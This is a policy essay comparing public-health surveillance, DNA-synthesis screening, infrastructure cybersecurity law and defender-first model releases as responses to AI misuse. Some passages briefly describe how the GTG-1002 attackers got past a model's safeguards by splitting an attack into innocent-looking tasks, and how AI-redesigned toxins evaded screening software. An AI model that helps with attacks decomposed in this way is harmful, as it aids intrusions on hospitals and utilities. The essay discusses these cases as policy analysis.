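Surveillance for AI misuse would start with incident reports. The oldest collections rely on the news. Volunteers and editors at the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project that began in 2020, record cases the press has covered, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically searches news stories. These collections help researchers spot new kinds of harm, but they can't show whether a harm is becoming more common, because journalists stop writing about a type of fraud once it is no longer new. Some developers also publish accounts of misuse they have disrupted, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002.

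Legal duties to report AI incidents are more recent. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines, from two days for infrastructure disruption to 15 for some other harms. In California, a law in force since January 2026 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

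California's definition is narrow. It covers misuse mainly when it causes a catastrophe (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) or when the theft of a model's parameters leads to someone being hurt. GTG-1002 would probably not have qualified, but it would have under a test like the one in the IHR. The campaign was highly unusual and its operators targeted organisations around the world, so it would have met two of the four criteria, enough to qualify. An official would have heard about it within days, whether or not anyone had died.

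Even with a lower bar, these systems would miss some incidents. The reporting duties fall on developers, and the developer of an open-weight model usually can't see what people do with their copies. Victims can see the damage but often can't tell what tool was used. A hospital that finds its files encrypted can't easily tell whether a person or a model wrote the malicious code, so the report it files under cyber-incident rules may not mention AI.

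Incident counts are also hard to interpret. A developer with good monitoring will find more misuse than a careless one, so it will look worse on a list of incidents. Epidemiologists have the same problem, because more testing finds more cases, so they record how many tests they did. AI developers could likewise report how many accounts they reviewed and how they chose those accounts.

The WHO collects reports of disease from governments, follows up rumours and declares emergencies, but no organisation does the same for AI. The channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 links only those two countries.

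### DNA orders

An attacker who wants to turn a model's advice into a biological weapon needs physical materials, and suppliers can refuse to provide them. Of these materials, synthetic DNA has attracted the most attention. Laboratories order it online by sending a sequence to a company that manufactures it. In 2002 researchers showed that they could make poliovirus by chemical synthesis, and suppliers began to worry about who their customers were. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes American practice since then as a progression of reactive steps by companies and the government.

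In the usual procedure, the supplier compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. This resembles a drug distributor's check for suspicious orders, with the advantage that the supplier can examine the product's design as well as the quantity. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company, calls the present arrangement "largely an honor system". Screening costs money and delays some orders, so a firm that skips it may win business from one that doesn't (Gammack, *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*).

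On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced its 2024 DNA-screening framework with a stricter policy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the rules. Anyone who takes federal money for life-sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders above a short minimum length with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, must refuse jobs that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from federal grants for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

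The policy does not cover private companies and individuals who take no federal research money, and suppliers that serve only such customers have little reason to pay for screening. It is also limited to the United States and to new benchtop machines. 王 reports that Gronvall worries about the many older machines already in laboratories, and that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, doubts NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly. A future president could revise or drop the policy.

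Congress could close the gap for private buyers. Senator Tom Cotton's bill, S. 3741, would have the Commerce Department require all gene-synthesis providers to screen orders and customers (National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026), and the House has its own bill. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting such a law, along with leaders of American DNA manufacturers (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). The AI companies have some self-interest here, since the cost falls on another industry and the rule doesn't restrict their models, but that doesn't make it a bad rule.

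The British government published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in October 2024. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening compulsory in the EU, but the European Parliament and the member governments must agree before it becomes law. In the meantime, American rules might have some effect abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that even without a treaty, foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market.

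Published tests suggest that the voluntary system has large gaps. In one, MIT researchers, with the FBI's knowledge, placed disguised orders that should have raised questions, and most of the suppliers filled them. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that common screening software often missed them. The team told the software's makers before publishing, and the updated versions caught most of the redesigned sequences but not all. This is fairly encouraging because it shows that screeners can patch their software as other software companies do, but it also means that the list of dangerous sequences needs continual updating.

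### Oversight of dual-use research

Scientists sometimes make a pathogen more dangerous to learn how to stop it. Such work is dual-use, meaning the results might help a vaccine developer or an attacker. Oversight is supposed to prevent accidents and to limit the dangerous organisms and methods that others could steal or copy.

The US government rewrote its rules on high-risk life sciences research in July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that some experiments "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance". Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains the procedure. Before applying for federal money, the lead scientist must state in writing whether the work could make a biological agent more harmful in any of several listed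 ways, such as by helping it spread or resist treatment. The government won't fund work that seeks such a result, or has a substantial risk of producing it, if the consequences for society could be serious. Where the risk is smaller, an independent body reviews the project first. If an approved project becomes dangerous, the scientists must stop at once and notify the authorities within 24 hours.

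Earlier rules relied mainly on lists of pathogens, while the new ones classify experiments by what they could produce, whichever organism they start with. The new rules will therefore cover an agent that nobody has seen before, which is useful if AI tools can design one. But this approach also makes them vaguer. Even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that the wording will confuse researchers, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

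The policy mostly exempts purely computational research, even when it is used to design new biological agents, but it applies once someone proposes to make the design in a laboratory. A government group will monitor how AI and biology develop together, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Privately funded research is again the largest gap. The law firm Jones Day (2026) reports that, by the policy's own account, stopping all such work in the country would take an act of Congress.

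| | Screening of DNA orders | Oversight of dual-use research |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Compulsory for buyers with federal life-sciences funding, in full from October 2027; no general federal law for others | Funding ban on the most dangerous experiments and review of others; most private work outside |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance from 2024 | Checks by research funders; laws on securing listed pathogens and on genetic modification |
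| European Union | Compulsory screening proposed in December 2025 | Laws on genetically modified microbes and on exports; security review of EU-funded projects; national rules differ |

These rules would hardly affect an attacker who has no laboratory post and works alone with a chatbot, because such a person doesn't apply for grants. They matter more for trained insiders. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Someone in his position would probably have passed a customer check.

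### Late alarms

Surveillance detects harm only after someone has suffered it, so it always starts too late for some people. How much that matters depends on how the harm grows. With an R₀ of 3 and no immunity, an outbreak reaches about 40 cases in total after three rounds of infection and 364 after five. Faster reporting can give officials extra days at the start, when they make a large difference.

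A power cut or a data theft does its damage all at once, and people whose records are stolen can't make them private again. Containment can at best protect the next target. The case for public-health governance is therefore strongest for harms that spread or repeat, and weakest for a single catastrophic attack, where only prevention or fast repair would help the victims.

Detection is often worse than the theory assumes. The United States has intercepted dangerous biological material more by luck than by design, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*. Unlicensed laboratories have operated until someone found them by accident, and border agents have no standard procedure for identifying a suspect sample. Finding the attacker is harder still. A bipartisan commission on biodefence, cited in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*,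 thinks the country is not fully ready to determine who carried out the next biological attack. In Oregon, investigators took a year to identify the attackers, and succeeded only after members of the commune fell out with one another.

### Governments and firms that keep quiet

The first SARS patients fell ill in southern China in November 2002. The authorities didn't report the outbreak to the WHO until February, and in April they were still understating the number of cases in Beijing. Anger about this helped produce the regulations of 2005, but those contain no penalty for governments that break them.

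Honest governments may be penalized instead. In November 2021, scientists in South Africa identified the Omicron variant of COVID-19, and the country reported it within days. Dozens of governments promptly banned flights from southern Africa, although the variant had already reached other continents. A health minister elsewhere could reasonably have concluded that it was better to delay reporting.

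AI companies have similar incentives, since a firm that reports misuse exposes a weakness in its own product. A reporting law could make firms less reluctant to report by keeping early reports confidential and not treating them as an admission of fault. It could also let the authority act on tips from employees, customers and security researchers, as the WHO acts on press reports. The dispute over pathogen sharing suggests that those who report also need something in return. A hospital that reports an attack should receive warnings and fixes developed from other victims' reports.

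None of this will persuade a state to report its own operation. In that case surveillance has to rely on the victims.

### Attackers who read the rules

Unlike viruses, human attackers can study a defense and look for ways around it. In June 2017, a month after WannaCry, the NotPetya attack exploited the same Windows vulnerability but also stole passwords from one machine to log in to the next. A single unpatched computer could therefore infect patched ones, and the epidemic threshold for that patch was no longer much use.

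DNA screening has a comparable weakness. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a 2030 target for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and for 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent of suppliers screen, and 90 per cent of those catch a given dangerous order, a buyer who picks a supplier at random has a 72 per cent chance of being caught. A buyer who knows which suppliers don't screen can avoid that risk. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want enough secrecy that a bad actor can't easily tell which suppliers would let an order through. Coverage of 80 per cent would end many epidemics, but it is a weak defence against someone who seeks out the suppliers that don't screen.

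The same secrecy makes it hard for the public to judge whether the system works. Incident reports pose a similar problem, because attackers can learn how they were caught from the same details that help defenders recognise an attack. Health agencies rarely have to worry about this and publish most of what they learn. An AI incident agency would probably have to send technical details to defenders first and publish a summary later.

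### Liberty

Public-health powers can be harsh. Mary Mallon, a New York cook who carried typhoid without feeling ill, spent about 26 years in forced isolation, although she had committed no crime. Many governments used quarantine orders and closed borders during COVID-19, and some kept them long after the benefit was doubtful. The International Health Regulations require that health measures be no more intrusive than the reasonable alternatives, but governments largely judge for themselves whether their measures comply.

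Surveillance for AI misuse would burden mostly innocent people, because a developer that looks for attackers has to scan everyone's conversations. Suppose a model has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 are planning serious harm, and a detector catches 99 per cent of these and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It will flag 990 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people, so roughly 99 of every 100 alarms will be false. That may be tolerable if an alarm leads to a closer look by a trained reviewer, but if it leads straight to a closed account, a shared blacklist or a visit from the police, the system will harm far more innocent people than it catches attackers.

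Patients usually receive treatment in return for their details, whereas flagged AI users come under suspicion without any benefit to them. Doctors' duty of confidentiality also encourages sick people to come forward. AI users have no comparable protection in most places, and those who fear that a question about poisons or explosives will reach the police may instead ask an open-weight model whose use nobody monitors.

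## The case for critical-infrastructure governance

Governments can reduce the harm from AI misuse without reading anyone's conversations with a chatbot. They can require the operators of likely targets, such as power grids, waterworks, hospitals and banks, to secure their systems, report break-ins and plan how to keep working if their defences fail. Much of this law already exists, though legislators wrote most of it with human hackers in mind.

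### What operators have to do

The European Union's NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, covers 18 sectors, including energy, drinking water, health, banking and data centres. It generally applies to organisations with at least 50 employees, and to some smaller ones whose failure would do unusual damage. These organisations must assess their risks, keep backups, deal with known weaknesses, check their suppliers' security and control who can log in. Senior managers must approve these measures and can be personally liable for failures. The directive works through national laws, which governments had to pass by 17 October 2024. Most were late, and in May 2025 the European Commission sent formal warnings to 19 of the 27 member states. Germany's law took effect only that December.

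In August 2003 a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It prompted Congress to make electricity reliability standards compulsory two years later. The industry-funded North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces the standards, subject to approval by a federal commission. Its cybersecurity standards rank computer systems by how badly their loss could hurt the grid. Operators of the more important systems must restrict access, train staff, keep a recovery plan and check for new security patches at least every 35 days. They then have another 35 days to install a relevant patch or write a plan to reduce the risk another way.

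The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), a 2022 US law, is broader but demands less. It would require companies in 16 sectors to report cyber incidents, but not to patch anything. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* cites a government estimate that the requirement would cover about 316,000 organisations.

| | NIS2 | US electricity standards | CIRCIA, as proposed |
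|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 hours, final report a month later | One hour after the operator determines that the incident is reportable | 72 hours; 24 hours after paying a ransom |
| Main penalty | For the most important organisations, a maximum fine of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | More than $1.5 million per violation per day | Subpoena, then court action |
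| Status in late 2026 | In force through national laws, many of them late | In force since 2008 | Not yet in force |

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, missed an October 2025 deadline for the final CIRCIA rule. It sent the rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and the review was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA. National Law Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027, five years after Congress passed CIRCIA (*CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*).

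### Protection that doesn't depend on the model

A regulator that approves AI models has to predict what strangers might do with them. An electricity company has an easier task, because it knows which of its substations matter, which computers control them and what happens if they stop. Its regulator already has inspectors, legal powers and years of experience with the industry. A new AI agency would need a long time to acquire any of these.

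The protection also works regardless of which tools an attacker uses. A waterworks that takes its pump controls off the internet keeps online intruders from reaching them, whether those intruders use Claude, an open-weight model, a state's own model or no AI at all.

A Chinese engineer openly released ARTEX, an AI hacking framework, in July 2026 and withdrew it in October, but it kept spreading, according to Freedom Bunker's *Treasury Hacked Hours After CIA* (2026), which relays an FBI advisory and New York Times reporting. Freedom Bunker is a weak source for the details, but if its account is right, the developer could no longer stop the attacks, and protection then depended mostly on the targets' own defenses.

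Good operators can also limit the damage when an attack succeeds. In December 2015 hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations, switched the breakers by hand and restored supply within hours. That worked partly because the equipment was old enough to have a manual mode.

The effect of the American standards is hard to measure. No publicly known cyberattack has caused a large blackout in the United States, which is encouraging, but states that could cause one may be holding back until a war, and the standards have never been tested against a wartime attack.

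### Mythos Preview and the head start for defenders

Anthropic tested a related idea, that defenders should get a dangerous capability before attackers do. In April 2026, it gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that build or run important software, in a restricted release called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Fortune (2026) reported that roughly 40 more organisations could use the model to scan their own systems and open-source code. Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

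By early June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, or about 180 a day since the launch, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Many of the new organisations are software vendors. This is a sensible use of scarce access, because a vendor can send a repair to thousands of customers who will never use the model themselves.

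Anthropic counted the flaws itself, and it has a commercial interest in alarm about them because it sells a scanning product built on its public models. As a private firm, it also decided who got access first. Its 200 partners are a tiny fraction of the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers that it thinks will need such tools.

Anthropic expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. Counting from June 2026, defenders would lose their head start between December 2026 and June 2027.

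Banks organised fastest. Soon after the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with leading financial executives to discuss what the model could mean for them (*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a commentary from the think tank CSIS). Bank supervisors could do this because they deal with a fairly small number of large firms every week. In early December Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told a House committee that the Fed was still working closely with banks on using AI to find and patch flaws (FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*). The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, too many for officials to call their managers to one meeting.

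### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), turned defender-first access into a government programme. It would work like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of the model's cyber abilities.
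2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners. They get early access so that they can make critical infrastructure more secure.
4. The developer releases the model to everyone else when it likes.

All of this is voluntary for developers and, like the abandoned draft, the order doesn't authorize compulsory licensing. It binds only federal agencies. Still, developers weren't entirely free to choose, since ten days later the government used an export-control order to make Anthropic suspend access to newer models.

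The 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, not before public release, as press reports often describe them. The order is less protective than those reports suggest, because it sets no minimum time between the partners' access and the public's. A developer could give the government a model for 30 days, give a hospital software company one day with it before public release, and still follow every step.

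Semafor's *View* suggests that the government's own 30 days of early access could be valuable for offense as well as defense. The NSA breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones, so it may want to keep some flaws secret. The order does not require the agency to tell a software maker about a flaw it finds during that period.

BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, reports that the 30 days replaced the draft's 90 and that some in industry had pushed for 14. CSIS's commentators doubt that the final version will change much in practice, because the main American developers already had voluntary testing agreements with the Commerce Department. They also question putting the Treasury in charge of the work on software flaws when most of the government's technical experts are elsewhere.

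The order requires CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. But it provides no new money. It directs officials to look for existing grants that could go to people developing AI tools for detecting flaws, while a rural hospital is more likely to need someone to install the fixes.

### What agencies did with the order

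CISA acted first, issuing a directive on 10 June, BOD 26-04, that tells federal agencies which repairs are urgent (CISA (2026)). FedRAMP (2026), the government's programme for vetting cloud services, lists the four criteria: whether the affected system is exposed to the public, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much damage it can do. If a flaw meets all four, the agency must repair it within three days and check whether anyone has already broken in, as CyberScoop reported. Agencies had 180 days, until 7 December, to start meeting the directive's deadlines. Infrastructure operators don't have to follow the directive, although CISA "strongly encouraged" them to, according to AFCEA, an association for defence and security technology.

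The order also called for a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days. The White House announced it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, and The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* describes it as already operating by then. The clearinghouse receives reports of flaws that AI tools have found, checks them, removes duplicates and passes them to software makers through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University (Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*). This is useful because when several firms scan the same open-source program, its volunteer maintainers may otherwise get the same report many times.

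Gold Eagle has no power to make anyone repair a flaw. At launch, the administration had not named the outside participants or said which agency would run it day to day, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Mondaq's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* warned that the main legal protections for companies that share information about flaws would expire after 30 September unless Congress renewed them. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government had promised too much but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

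The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) objects to the design itself. It prefers decentralised disclosure, with Glasswing as the model, and warns that a state-run clearinghouse invites groupthink and regulatory capture. A central list of unrepaired flaws is also a target for theft. In November intruders got into the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the Treasury, which hosts Gold Eagle. The bureau reported a breach of its own systems only and did not reveal how the intruders got in (Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked*), so it's impossible to tell whether faster patching would have kept them out.

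The government finished the framework for early access to models in August, but an official gave no details (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House still hadn't published it on 10 September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and Semafor reports that it doesn't plan to. There may be good reasons to keep the tests secret, but there seems to be less reason to keep the public, or a water utility hoping to become a trusted partner, from knowing how the government chooses partners and how much time they get.

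### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

A head start only helps if someone uses it to close the hole. Several people have to act in turn:

1. **Check.** An expert confirms that the flaw is real and that an attacker could use it.
2. **Disclose.** The finder tells the software's maker privately.
3. **Repair.** The maker writes a patch and tests it.
4. **Publish.** The maker releases the patch to its customers.
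5. **Install.** Each operator tests the patch on its own system, arranges any downtime and installs it.

Mythos makes finding flaws much faster, and Anthropic says that checking, disclosing and patching them is now the bottleneck. Anthropic's partners also use the model to write patches, which should help with repairs. The model helps less with the last step, where a hospital has to decide when it can safely switch off a system that nurses are using.

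The queues were already growing. AI-found flaws are overwhelming CVE, the shared database that banks rely on and that gives each flaw a common number (American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'*). Luta Security, a consultancy that helps organisations handle reports of flaws, writes that open-source maintainers are "drowning in the output". CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called in August for "ruthless prioritization" (*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*), which amounts to admitting that many flaws will go unfixed.

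In 2024 organisations fully repaired 38 per cent of the vulnerabilities that Verizon counted, and in 2025 they repaired a smaller share, according to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, as cited by Tenable, a security company. Verizon's 2025 report put the median time to a full repair at 32 days for devices at the edge of a network, such as firewalls. Attackers are quicker. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, found that the average time from a patch's release to the first attack on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023.

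Once a patch is published, an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw, so operators need to install the patch before attackers exploit it. The table shows how many operators are still exposed if the rate of installation stays constant, so that half of those remaining install the patch in each median period.

| Median time to install | Exposed after 5 days | Exposed after 30 days | Exposed after 90 days |
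|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 31% | 0.1% | Practically none |
| 32 days | 90% | 52% | 14% |
| 180 days | 98% | 89% | 71% |

Suppose attackers get a model like Mythos 30 days after the patches come out. A sector that takes 32 days to install half its patches would still have about half its operators exposed. Tripling the head start to 90 days would cut the exposed share to 14 per cent. Halving the installation time instead would cut it to about 27 per cent, but would also help against every later flaw and against attackers who never needed the model. Among operators that take a median of 180 days to install patches, even a 90-day head start would leave most exposed.

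Three days may be too long for the worst flaws. In some ARTEX attacks, the intruders went from first contact to privileged access in less than three hours, if Freedom Bunker reports the FBI's advisory correctly. Operators therefore also need defences that work before the patch arrives, such as separate networks that stop someone with a stolen office password from reaching the pumps.

### Old machines, small utilities and uneven law

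Industrial controllers often run for 20 years or more, and their makers may have stopped issuing patches long ago. Even when a patch exists, a plant may have to wait months for a planned shutdown to install it. A list of newly found flaws is little help to operators who can't patch, but they can isolate the machine, monitor the network traffic around it, or keep the staff and spare parts needed to run by hand. In May 2026 CISA urged operators to plan how they would keep operating during an attack, which suits old equipment better than a three-day patching deadline.

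Many small operators lack even basic security. In November 2023 hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The device was reachable from the internet and still had the manufacturer's default password. Finding and fixing that weakness did not require a frontier model. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said in 2024 that more than 70 per cent of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 had violated basic legal requirements. More than nine in ten community water systems serve 10,000 people or fewer, and many have no cybersecurity specialist.

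Some of the weakest operators are also among the least regulated. NERC's standards cover the high-voltage grid but generally leave out the local lines that bring power to homes. When the EPA told states in 2023 to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems, three states and two water associations sued, and the agency withdrew the requirement within months. CIRCIA's draft exempts many small businesses. It covers water systems serving more than 3,300 people, hospitals with at least 100 beds and small rural hospitals with a special federal status, but it imposes only reporting duties on them.

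These gaps are less damaging than the gaps in DNA screening. A single careless DNA supplier can endanger people anywhere by serving an attacker, whereas a careless water utility mainly endangers its own customers. If well-defended utilities serve 80 per cent of people, those people are safer even though the rest aren't. Shared suppliers are the exception, because one flaw in a program that thousands of hospitals use can expose them all. Duties on these suppliers therefore do more good than duties on any single hospital.

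### Owners who don't pay for the damage

Private companies own much of this infrastructure, and they bear only part of the harm when it fails. In February 2024 criminals used stolen login details to enter the systems of Change Healthcare, a company that processes a large share of American medical claims. The entry point lacked multi-factor authentication, a routine second check on who is logging in. Pharmacies across the country struggled to process prescriptions, and the criminals took data on about 190 million people, most of whom had probably never heard of the company.

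Suppose a security upgrade costs a utility $1 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a major outage from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. An outage would cost the utility $10 million and its customers $200 million. On average, the upgrade saves the utility $400,000 a year, so a manager who looks only at the company's accounts will refuse it, even though it saves the company and its customers a combined $8.4 million a year.

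If inspectors catch half of the utilities that refuse the upgrade each year, a fine of a little over $1.2 million is enough to make the upgrade the cheaper choice. The maximum penalties under NIS2 and the electricity standards are well above that. CIRCIA would do much less to encourage the upgrade, because a company with very poor security can comply fully by reporting every break-in on time.

Fines work badly against a town-owned waterworks because the residents the rule is supposed to protect end up paying them. Governments would have to give such operators money or staff, or let a larger utility run their security. Electricity regulators already let companies recover reasonable security costs through customers' bills. That spreads the cost over everyone who benefits, but a town of 2,000 people has very few customers to share it.

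### AI laboratories and data centres as critical infrastructure

A separate proposal is to treat the AI industry itself as critical infrastructure. NIS2 already covers data centres, and the British government designated them critical national infrastructure in September 2024. AI has no sector of its own among the 16 critical-infrastructure sectors in the United States, although the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a centre through which companies could share information about threats to AI. Designation alone imposes few duties in America, so its effect would depend on the rules that came with it.

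One reason to govern AI as critical infrastructure is that hospitals, banks and public offices increasingly depend on a few models, so an outage at one developer or data centre could stop work in many places. Existing infrastructure rules suit that danger well, because a data centre needs backup power and a recovery plan much as a telephone exchange does.

The other reason is theft. Stealing a frontier model's parameters doesn't interrupt the developer's service, so a test based on how many people would suffer if the system failed could miss a small laboratory with few customers and a very dangerous model. Rules against theft would have to depend on what the model can do, and would resemble rules for guarding nuclear material more than reliability standards for electricity.

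Large American developers might fall under CIRCIA anyway, as information-technology companies. They would then probably have to report the theft of a model's parameters within 72 hours, which would be a gain. But the law defines an incident in terms of harm to a company's own systems or the information on them. In the GTG-1002 campaign, the hackers used Claude through accounts, without breaking into Anthropic. The duty to report would have fallen on the organisations they attacked, which could not see what the model was doing.

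## The case against restricting models

Some researchers, companies and officials think governments should let developers release general-purpose models without a licence. They would rely instead on measures that don't restrict models, such as hospitals separating their networks and keeping backups. They would also punish people who use AI to commit crimes and make negligent firms pay for the harm they cause.

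Supporters of this view differ over how much other regulation they would accept. David Sacks, the White House technology adviser, opposes government approval of models but has called transparency standards and truly independent audits a good idea, according to 凤凰网科技's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg interview. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* reports that by August 2026 more than 270 companies and organisations had signed a letter calling for wider use of open-weight models. Nvidia, one of the first signatories, has a commercial interest in wider use because it sells chips for running such models.

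### What a model can't see

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest argument against restricting models in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to change society as electricity and the internet did, over decades and under human control, and they think ordinary institutions can manage most of its dangers.

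Their main point about misuse is that a model usually can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. In phishing, for example, a criminal sends a false message to trick someone into giving up a password. The attacker searches social media for personal details, picks a target, writes a persuasive email and uses the stolen password. No single step is necessarily criminal, and a request to write the email doesn't reveal whether it is for marketing or fraud. Only the attacker's program connects the steps. A developer therefore has to refuse many legitimate requests or let many harmful ones through. The GTG-1002 hackers exploited this weakness when they split their attacks into innocent-looking tasks.

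A model could judge requests better if it knew more about its user. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this would require wide access to private data, which would give attackers something new to steal.

The argument is stronger against refusal training than against monitoring, because monitoring can detect patterns across many requests, as Anthropic's monitoring did with GTG-1002. But no one can monitor an open-weight model that way.

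Narayanan and Kapoor accept that safeguards deter casual attackers, but they want the main defences to be closer to the victims. Defences against phishing include email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, and staff training. For biological weapons, they favour screening people who order materials. These measures, like the security duties on infrastructure operators, work whichever model the attacker used.

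### The trouble with keeping models scarce

Narayanan and Kapoor use the term non-proliferation for licensing, bans on open-weight models and export controls. They think such policies are very hard to enforce because the methods for building capable models are widely known and the cost keeps falling. Criminals can ignore a licensing rule. As more people become able to train a dangerous model, a government needs ever harsher powers to stop them all.

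Restricting models also creates dangers. If thousands of products depend on the same few models, one flaw can expose them all, much as worms in the 2000s spread through computers that nearly all ran Windows. A society that has relied on keeping a capability secret is badly prepared if someone steals it. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that restricted releases may concentrate power in a few companies and American agencies and draw money away from patching.

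In May 2026 the two researchers answered the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's risks justify extraordinary regulation. Their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, lists three features that make a measure extraordinary: it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened, burdens firms that did not commit the harm, or bypasses the normal legislative process. The more of these features a measure has, the more justification they demand. By this standard they regard voluntary testing before release as mild and chip export controls as modest. They also ask where supporters of stronger measures would stop, and whether they would restrict open-weight models, require approval of every release, or control where AI researchers may travel.

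Opponents of restricting models mainly cite encryption as a precedent. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption and investigated the programmer Phil Zimmermann under arms-export law for releasing an encryption program. Courts and later officials rolled the restrictions back, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The policy was still doing damage in 2015, when researchers found that many websites accepted the weakened codes designed for export, which attackers could break.

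They also cite fuzzers, programs that bombard software with unexpected inputs until it crashes. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no human can match, yet anyone can download them, and defenders have gained the most from them. Neither precedent fits Mythos very well. Encryption mainly protects the people who use it. A fuzzer usually reports only that a program crashed, and someone with skill still has to turn the crash into an attack, whereas Mythos can do much of that work.

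### Delay, speech and small developers

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026), a response to Kevin Hassett's remark about approving models like drugs, argues that caution also harms people. The FDA first approved propranolol, a beta blocker, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay cites estimates that delays to beta blockers caused thousands of deaths a year. The agency has little incentive to hurry, because the public blames officials when an approved drug injures someone but rarely notices the patients who die waiting.

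The essay contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with AI models that "often come and go in just 10-15 months". This comparison makes approval look slower than it is, since the longer figure runs from the drug's discovery and includes years of laboratory work and trials. Caution in approving drugs also kept thalidomide off the American market. Still, delay harms third parties, for example when a model that could have found a flaw in their hospital's software arrives a year late.

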